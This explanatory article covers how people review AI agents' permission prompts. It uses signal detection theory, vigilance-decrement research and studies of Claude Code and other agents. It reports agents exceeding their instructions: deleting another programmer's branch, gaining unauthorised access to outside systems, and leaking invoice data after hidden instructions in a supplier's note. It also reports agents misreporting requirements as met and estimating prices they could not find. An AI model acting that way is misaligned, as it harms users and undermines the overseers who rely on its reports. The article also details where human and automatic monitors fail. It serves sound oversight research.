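# Vigilance and contrast effects when people review streams of AI agent actions

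## What does a person approving AI agent actions see and decide?

Human approval of agent actions is a safety practice in which a person permits or refuses the steps that an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes to take on a computer, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message. Most requests are harmless, but a few would delete work, expose a password or send confidential data to a stranger. The person must stop these and let the rest through. Airport baggage screeners do a similar task when they search long runs of ordinary bags for a rare weapon, and psychologists have studied such tasks for decades. Direct measurements of people approving agent actions began to appear only in 2026.

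*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes two main parts of an AI agent: a large language model that turns a user's goal into a plan, and an action layer that carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services. When asked about a faulty program, a chatbot replies with advice, whereas an agent opens the program's files, edits them, runs the program to check the fix, and tries again if the fault remains. The user leaves the agent to choose the steps as well as carry them out, so one short request can lead to dozens of actions that the user never specified.

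### The permission prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a typical permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows a box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed instructions). The box contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes or no, or can answer yes and either turn off prompts for commands of that kind or switch to automatic review. Before the agent edits a file, the user sees the proposed change. A prompt to send a message may name the recipient and the attachment. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an agent requests approval to send a file called report.csv to an auditor.

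Many actions never reach a person. Claude Code lists files and searches text without asking, because such commands normally change nothing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting under which it asks only when it needs to go beyond a restricted area, and another under which it never asks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic classifier has judged the actions in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. These settings determine the review queue, which is the sequence of agent actions that a person has to approve or reject. They also determine its prevalence, the share of actions in the queue that are dangerous.

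The user's answers also change the queue. Someone who tells the agent to stop asking about test commands removes a group of mostly harmless requests. The user may not have thought carefully about whether to trust the agent before making that choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

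### Three arrangements for review

The person who answers the prompts is usually the one who gave the agent its task. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users pursue their own goal with the agent while also granting permissions, checking the accuracy of its choices, judging the safety of its steps and trying to foresee the consequences. They have the big advantage of knowing what they asked for, but they also have a reason to approve without checking, since every prompt holds up their own work.

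An organisation can instead give the decisions to a dedicated reviewer. A filter program, or guard, lets routine actions pass and sends the doubtful ones to this person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and argues that the busier guard can have the worse outcome because its reviewer tires. A dedicated reviewer has no project of their own waiting, and the organisation can set the order of items, the pace and the shift length. But the reviewer did not write the original request and may know little about the project. Of the three arrangements, this one is the most like airport screening, so findings from screening should apply to it more readily than to prompts that interrupt a programmer.

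In an audit, the reviewer reads the record of a run that has already ended, so they can see where the steps led but can't stop any of them. The main difficulty is length. In one run that Passi and Singh cite, the five agents in the Magentic-One system exchanged 90 messages while working out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Still, an audit can find errors that a check of the result would miss. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent that was supposed to average the movements of a group of flies used a single fly instead, and its figures happened to fall within the permitted tolerance. Software does the first reading of larger archives. Anthropic ran an AI search over roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' systems, and found three incidents.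 It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

One person can work under more than one of these arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats "user" and "overseer" as roles, and gives the example of a radiologist who overrules a diagnostic system's reading of one scan and also reports the pattern of errors to the system's maintainers.

### Ten prompts, one of them dangerous

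Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to correct the due date on invoices, clean up afterwards and tell a colleague, Priya, when the work is ready. The agent reads the relevant files without asking and then makes ten requests for approval.

| Prompt | Kind | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command | `npm test` (run the tests) |
| 2 | File edit | A new formula for the due date in `invoice.js` |
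| 3 | Command | `npm test` |
| 4 | File edit | An extra test for dates at the end of a month |
| 5 | Command | `npm test` |
| 6 | Command | `rm -rf dist/` (clear old build output) |
| 7 | Command | `git commit -am "Fix due date"` (record the changes) |
| 8 | Command | `git push origin due-date` (upload the changes) |
| 9 | Command | `git push origin --delete due-date-old tax-rounding` (clean up old branches) |
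| 10 | Message | To Priya: "The due-date fix is ready for review." |

Prompt 9 is the dangerous one because approving it would delete two branches, which are parallel versions of the code, from the company's shared server. The agent made `due-date-old`, but `tax-rounding` holds a week of another programmer's work that exists nowhere else. The names are invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent selected branches on the server by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

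Prompt 6 looks more alarming because `rm -rf` deletes a whole folder without asking for confirmation, but this folder contains only output that the next build will recreate. Players of a browser game about approving an agent's commands blocked this same command 45% of the time, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

Stopping prompt 9, the dangerous request, is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Stopping prompt 6, which is harmless, is a false alarm. The textbook term for approving a harmless request is "correct rejection", which is awkward here because the reviewer approves the action. One dangerous request in ten is a prevalence of 10%, far higher than a programmer would see in ordinary work.

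### Signal detection theory

The hit rate alone cannot show whether someone reviews well, because a programmer who refuses all ten requests catches the deletion but gets no work done. Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones from how ready the reviewer is to reject, both of which affect the hit rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe monitoring as gathering cues until the evidence warrants intervention.

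In this theory, every action gives the reviewer an impression of danger that falls somewhere on a single scale. Harmless actions mostly give weak impressions, and dangerous ones give stronger impressions on average. There are exceptions, since prompt 6 is harmless but gives a fairly strong impression, and prompt 9 is dangerous but may not give a strong one. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with harmless actions on the left and dangerous ones on the right. The reviewer sets a cutoff on the scale and rejects everything above it. Because the curves overlap, the reviewer can't reject every dangerous action without also rejecting some harmless ones.

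The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer rejects, which equals the area of the dangerous curve above the cutoff. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejects. A function called z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a standard guide to the calculations. The two measures that matter most here are sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

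d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas follow from the picture. With zero halfway between the two peaks, the dangerous curve peaks at d′/2, the harmless curve peaks at −d′/2 and the cutoff is at c. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. Sensitivity, d′, is therefore the distance between the peaks in standard deviations, and a reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. A reviewer with a positive c is conservative and needs a lot of evidence before rejecting an action, while one with a negative c rejects readily.

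Two hypothetical reviewers, Ana and Ben, each stop 80% of dangerous actions, but Ana also stops 5% of harmless actions and Ben stops 30%. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, Ana's d′ is 2.49 and her c is 0.40. For Ben, z(0.30) is −0.524, so his d′ is 1.37 and his c is −0.16. He matches Ana's hit rate only because he rejects actions far more readily. In a queue of 1,000 actions with ten dangerous ones, each would stop about eight of the ten, but Ana would also stop about 50 harmless actions and Ben 297.

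Now suppose that Ana becomes more reluctant to reject actions and stops only 1% of harmless ones, while her sensitivity stays at 2.49. Her hit rate falls from 80% to 56%, and her c rises to 1.08. She still tells dangerous actions from harmless ones as well as before, but someone who looked only at her misses might conclude that she had stopped paying attention. The right criterion for a queue where danger is rare depends on how bad each kind of error is.

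The measures need a fair number of dangerous items. If a reviewer has seen only one, the hit rate is either 0 or 1, and z is infinite for both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of dangerous items, and adjusts false alarms the same way. This correction gives misleading results in a queue as short as the programmer's. Someone who approves all ten prompts without reading them has a true sensitivity of zero, but gets a corrected H of 0.25 and a corrected F of 0.05, which give a d′ of 0.97. Researchers therefore have to show each reviewer many dangerous items or pool the answers of many reviewers.

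The formulas also assume that the two curves have the same width, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls the basic equal variance Gaussian model. This assumption may fit agent actions poorly, because dangerous requests range from wiping a whole disk to a push that is slightly too broad, and a single d′ averages over all of them.

### Four reasons why a reviewer may miss

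The most familiar effect is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which detection falls as a monitoring session goes on. In data, it would appear as a hit rate that drops with time on task, even when the share of dangerous items and the look of the prompts stay constant.

Reviewers can miss dangerous actions because such actions are rare, even at the start of a session. Under this low-prevalence effect, reviewers would miss a larger share of dangerous actions when one action in a hundred is dangerous than when one in two is, after the same time at work.

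People can respond less to a prompt as they see it repeatedly, which is called habituation. If this were happening, detection would worsen with each similar-looking prompt and recover when the prompt's appearance changed, even if the reviewer had not rested.

The previous action may also affect how the reviewer judges the current one, so the same action could receive different verdicts depending on what came before it. The judgement may move away from the previous action (a contrast effect), so that a mild action looks milder after a flagrant one, or towards it (an assimilation effect).

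An ordinary session mixes all four. By prompt 9 the programmer has been working for a while, has met no danger, has answered eight similar boxes and has just approved another command that begins with `git push origin`. The research mixes them too. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered, but both working time and repetition grow with the number of prompts. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so rarity was a factor throughout. In the scalex.dev game about a third of the commands were threats, which largely removes rarity as a factor, but the game adds a running clock.

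Any of the four could lower sensitivity (d′), raise the cutoff (c), or do both. A reviewer who no longer reads the commands has lost sensitivity, while one who reads them but has come to expect nothing bad may only have moved the cutoff. The two problems may need different remedies.

### How agent actions differ from X-ray images

Much of what psychologists know about rare targets comes from studies of people searching pictures, such as X-rays of luggage. A knife in a suitcase appears in the X-ray, even if it lies at an odd angle, but the text of a command may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, a short command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In the scalex.dev game, the threat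 that players approved most often was `npm run analyze`. The command was familiar, but the script it ran sent data to an outside server. The game displayed that script in a log just above the prompt, so players who read the log could see what the command would do.

The danger of an action also depends on its context. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but would be a leak if the store were public. scalex.dev reports that players split almost evenly over a command to display a settings file called `.zshrc`, where only some programmers keep passwords or other secrets. This makes hit and false alarm rates hard to measure, because someone must label each action dangerous or harmless in advance, and the right label for this command varies from one computer to the next.

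Unlike successive bags on a conveyor belt, which usually belong to different passengers, an agent's successive requests belong to one piece of work, and the danger may lie in their combination. In the example from Hossain and colleagues, the user had told the agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the request to send the file has no grounds to refuse it, however alert they are.

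The study suggests how much the missing history matters. Each participant used one of four interfaces to judge equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. One interface restated the user's instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. People using it distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than people using a conventional prompt (d′ of 1.77 against 1.26) and rejected requests more readily (c of 0.19 against 0.75). These values, calculated from pooled counts, are rough because only 20 people used each interface.

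Because the actions are related, one decision can reasonably have some influence on the next, whereas a baggage screener would be wrong to judge a stranger's bag by the one before it. For example, a reviewer who has just caught an agent deleting a colleague's work has good reason to look harder at its next request. The reviewer's refusal can also change what the agent does next. If a Claude Code user refuses an action and types a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues, perhaps with a variant of the same step. To isolate a contrast effect, an experimenter would have to use a preceding action that carries no information about the next one, such as a request from a different agent on an unrelated task.

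## How often do reviewers stop a dangerous agent action?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In two other studies, the rates were roughly 60% and 67%, but a third or more of the actions in each study were bad. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so no single figure describes human review.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

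Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automatic classifier on the same commands.

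The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
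| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. The testers would have stopped few of those, since they refused only 6 of the 116.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the overall refusal rate of 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Tiredness and habit are obvious possible causes of the drop, but the study's design doesn't rule out others.

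### Limits of the design

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through" the session, and does not say whether it chose the position at random. Even if it did, only testers with long sessions could have seen the command after 50 prompts. Those testers may have been quick to approve, and might have approved a dangerous command at the fifth prompt too. Their tasks may also have produced more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level, which is some evidence that the later commands were not harder to recognise, but it does not show that the early and late testers were alike.

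Anthropic doesn't give the size of the two groups either. If the later group had 100 testers, 5% would be five refusals, with a plausible range of about 2% to 11%. That whole range is below 17%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the later group was very small.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic did not publish the human testers' false alarm rate, which is how often they refused harmless prompts. Without it, nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion, so the next table combines the 13.6% hit rate with three assumed false alarm rates.

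| Assumed false alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

If the testers' false alarm rate was 1%, they had a moderate ability to recognise danger but were very reluctant to refuse. If it was 13.6%, they were refusing at random. The criterion is conservative in every row, so the testers were probably reluctant to refuse, but their sensitivity could have been anything from moderate to none.

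The fall in the hit rate over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early on. With a hit rate of 17%, that gives a d′ of 0.93. If they still refused 3% of harmless prompts later, when they stopped only 5% of dangerous commands, their d′ had dropped to 0.24 and they could barely distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if they refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts later, their d′ was still 0.93 and only their criterion had risen, from 1.42 to 2.11. Counting the harmless prompts that testers refused early and late would distinguish these cases.

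The setting may have affected the results in either direction. Testers were doing a paid exercise on code that wasn't theirs, so some may have noticed that a command would wipe a folder and approved it because they would lose nothing of value. They might have refused the same command in their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than a programmer working alone.

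The experiment provides no evidence about contrast effects. The swap affected only one prompt, and Anthropic does not report trying to vary the prompt just before it.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. The company reported 93% in an earlier post. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

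The approval rate alone doesn't show how often reviewers stop dangerous actions, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything in a queue with few dangerous actions. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and that users refuse 300 prompts in all, for an approval rate of 97%. The users could have caught all ten dangerous prompts and refused 2.9% of the harmless ones, or missed all ten and refused 3.0% of the harmless ones.

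A 97% approval rate would be alarming if dangerous actions were common. If 1,000 of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, users who refused only 300 prompts would have approved at least 700 dangerous actions. Nobody has published the prevalence of dangerous actions in ordinary Claude Code sessions, but it is probably far below 10%. Not every refusal is about danger, either, since a programmer may refuse a harmless command to have the agent try another approach.

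Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands, so they clearly don't approve everything the tool shows them. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as the approach or the amount of work, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. We can't conclude that users scrutinise plans more closely than commands without also knowing how many of each deserved rejection.

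Many users no longer get prompts for some or all actions, and vigilance can't help them stop an action they never see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad. Also, 62% had at some time turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

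New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to Anthropic usage data described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be watching the work as it happens.

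Wu and colleagues also provide better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure. They asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

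Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more freely. These figures come from volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so they don't measure how many dangerous actions developers approved.

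Anthropic tried to measure actual harm by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

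### Hits and false alarms in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both whether reviewers approved necessary actions and whether they refused actions that overreached. In one part of the study, 34 people who did not work in software approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant over an invented day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

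The participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false alarm rate of 5.9%. These averages give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66, so the participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approval.

Their decisions depended heavily on the action:

| Excessive action | Participants who approved it (of 34) |
|---|---|
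| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

The airport call was outside the assignment but posed little danger, and many participants may have welcomed it. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the excessive actions. But about a third of them let the assistant permanently delete a file they had not asked it to delete.

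Players of the scalex.dev game did about as well, missing roughly one threat in three. Both groups had advantages over Anthropic's testers. Excessive actions made up 39% of Yan's queue, and the game had about the same share of threats. The participants only had to review actions, while Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions in a study that took about 11 minutes. The game's players knew they were looking for threats. Any of these differences could have raised the hit rate. Neither study varied the share of bad actions while keeping everything else the same, so neither can show how much of the difference in hit rates comes from how rare bad actions are.

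### How the display affects error finding

The way an agent's steps are displayed may affect which errors a reviewer finds in an audit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its plan and actions with explanations and screenshots.

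In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work. They got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and day tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and several checked it only when the final answer looked odd.

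The second study tested three shorter types of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph that linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. For each type of summary, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
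|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Linked paragraph | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process prominent but can hide a mistake within a step, which may be why it did worst. However, each design had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the tasks were. The specification also took the longest to use.

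For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard trace. The effect size was 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the new display did not clearly improve accuracy.

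The published averages imply that the small gain came from fewer wrong rejections. Participants would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but wrongly rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new display. When they caught an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the standard trace and 230 with the new display, although this difference is uncertain with so few people.

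The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average with the new display and 3.6 with the standard trace. The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a check mark.

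Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants failed to fix a hidden defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. So an organisation can't rely on reviewers to report when their checking has become inadequate.

### Prompts that leave out the danger

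Permission prompts can also leave out information the reviewer needs, as with `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classified the causes of 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 were incidents of confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, used an agent to label the full set and then reviewed its labels.

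Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A few reports involved both problems. The researchers argue that the two are connected, because a stream of prompts that users can't interpret encourages them to allow everything.

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the old and new words. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, the command that made the edit. The request was harmless, but the user had to work out what the whole chain did to be sure of that.

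The reports can't provide a miss rate, because they leave out the dangerous actions that users stopped and never wrote about. They do show that a miss can cause irreversible damage, which occurred in 40% of the incidents and attacks with a known outcome.

Automatic reviewers have the same difficulty with commands that hide their effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared Claude Code's built-in classifier with an approver called CAPER, which receives a report of each command's observed effects. On one set of dangerous tasks, harm occurred in 62.7% of cases with the built-in classifier and 6.9% with CAPER. On another set, the rates were much closer, at 14.8% and 10.0%.

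On the tasks where the gap was large, CAPER blocked the harmful command 84.3% of the time and the corresponding command in a safe version of the task only 1.0% of the time. Without the report of effects, the same approver blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe versions. The report made the approver better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, which a stricter criterion could not have done.

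The 89% in Anthropic's experiment applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

People may also benefit from seeing effects, as participants did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic does not report explaining effects to its testers, so their low hit rate does not show how well they would have done with an explanation.

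## Why does scrutiny fall as a session goes on?

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after many prompts. This kind of decline is one of the oldest findings in applied psychology. During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. His experiments demonstrated the decline, which is called the vigilance decrement, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for agent approval because a rest, a redesigned prompt or a different mix of requests might each fix one kind of decline but not another.

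### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so 1% of the movements were targets. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

In Mackworth's two-hour clock test, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that people who took a break recovered fully. Other participants were waiting for a telephone call as they watched. After an hour, a caller encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. But people did no better when Mackworth told them to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone".

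In later experiments the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies and found only a small loss when the target stayed still, such as a light that became brighter. The loss was larger for moving targets like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. The text in a permission prompt doesn't move, so the smaller loss is probably the better guide. Teichner also complained that researchers rarely took a baseline measure of detection before the watch began. Many averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the decline.

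### Exhaustion, wandering attention or a stricter criterion

According to resource theory, close watching is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than a person can restore it. As capacity runs down, the observer takes in less from each item and gets worse at telling targets from everything else. This loss of sensitivity should be greatest when the task is difficult.

Other psychologists think scrutiny falls because observers get bored. Their capacity stays the same, but their attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. Sometimes it leaves the task completely, and they answer without taking in the item. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) calls this a lapse and treats the answer as a guess.

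Observers may also report fewer targets because they have learned that targets are rare, rather than because they are tired or bored. People often begin a session expecting too many targets, perhaps because practice contained many, and raise their criterion as they learn there are fewer. In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found support for this idea. Observers at first reported more targets than there were, and the number of reports fell towards the true number over the session.

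False alarms can help separate these explanations. Ana, the hypothetical reviewer from the first section, stops 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose her hit rate later falls to 64%. The table shows how her false alarm rate would change if only one thing had changed.

| What changed | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of session) | 80% | 5% |
| She approves 20% of prompts unread | 64% | 4% |
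| Her criterion becomes stricter | 64% | 1.7% |
| Her sensitivity falls | 64% | 12% |

An organisation that counted only missed dangers could not tell the last three rows apart. Even if it also counted false alarms, it could easily misread lapses. If Ana approves a fifth of her prompts unread, the standard formulas give a d′ of 2.11 instead of 2.49 and a c of 0.70 instead of 0.40. Her judgement on the prompts she reads has not changed, but these figures make her look less able to recognise danger and more reluctant to flag it.

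### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers first applied signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement in work that included two conflicting findings from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers' criterion for reporting a signal became stricter while their sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, held steady, whereas Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reviews 75 years of research and covers the debate that followed.

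Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly, at roughly 24 a minute or more, and the observer must also compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and concluded that the decline was much more widespread. Sensitivity fell in the large majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.73.

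Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these losses in sensitivity might be artefacts. In most vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms, so their false alarm rate can hardly fall. Suppose a reviewer refuses no harmless prompts in either half of a session, while their hit rate drops from 80% to 64%. The formula gives a fall of 0.48 in d′, even if the only change was that the reviewer needed stronger evidence before refusing a prompt.

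To test this, they asked people to watch a stream of words and report four-legged animals. For one group, the other words were a mix of household objects and animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers counted all the non-targets together, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When they compared the targets only with the other animals, sensitivity held steady and the criterion still became stricter. An experiment on agent approval could borrow the method by including harmless commands that look alarming, such as `rm -rf dist/`.

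Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings* that Thomson and colleagues' argument had theoretical and methodological faults. *The vigilance decrement* agrees that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the earlier research, and says that rejecting sensitivity loss entirely is unwarranted.

Researchers have since used a method that needs fewer assumptions. They vary the strength of the target and plot how often people report it, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious targets.

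McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last parts of a session in 99 young adults and found a stricter response criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity in the last part. Most later studies have confirmed only two of these three changes. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, analysed data from 553 people who had done a different task and found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. They suggested that sensitivity fell in McCarley and Yamani's study because participants had to remember a standard size, and their memory of it became less precise.

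*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) reported an online experiment that found no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a replication in which the criterion and lapses accounted for most of the decline.

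*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports the most demanding test. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss and traced that result to a badly specified statistical model.

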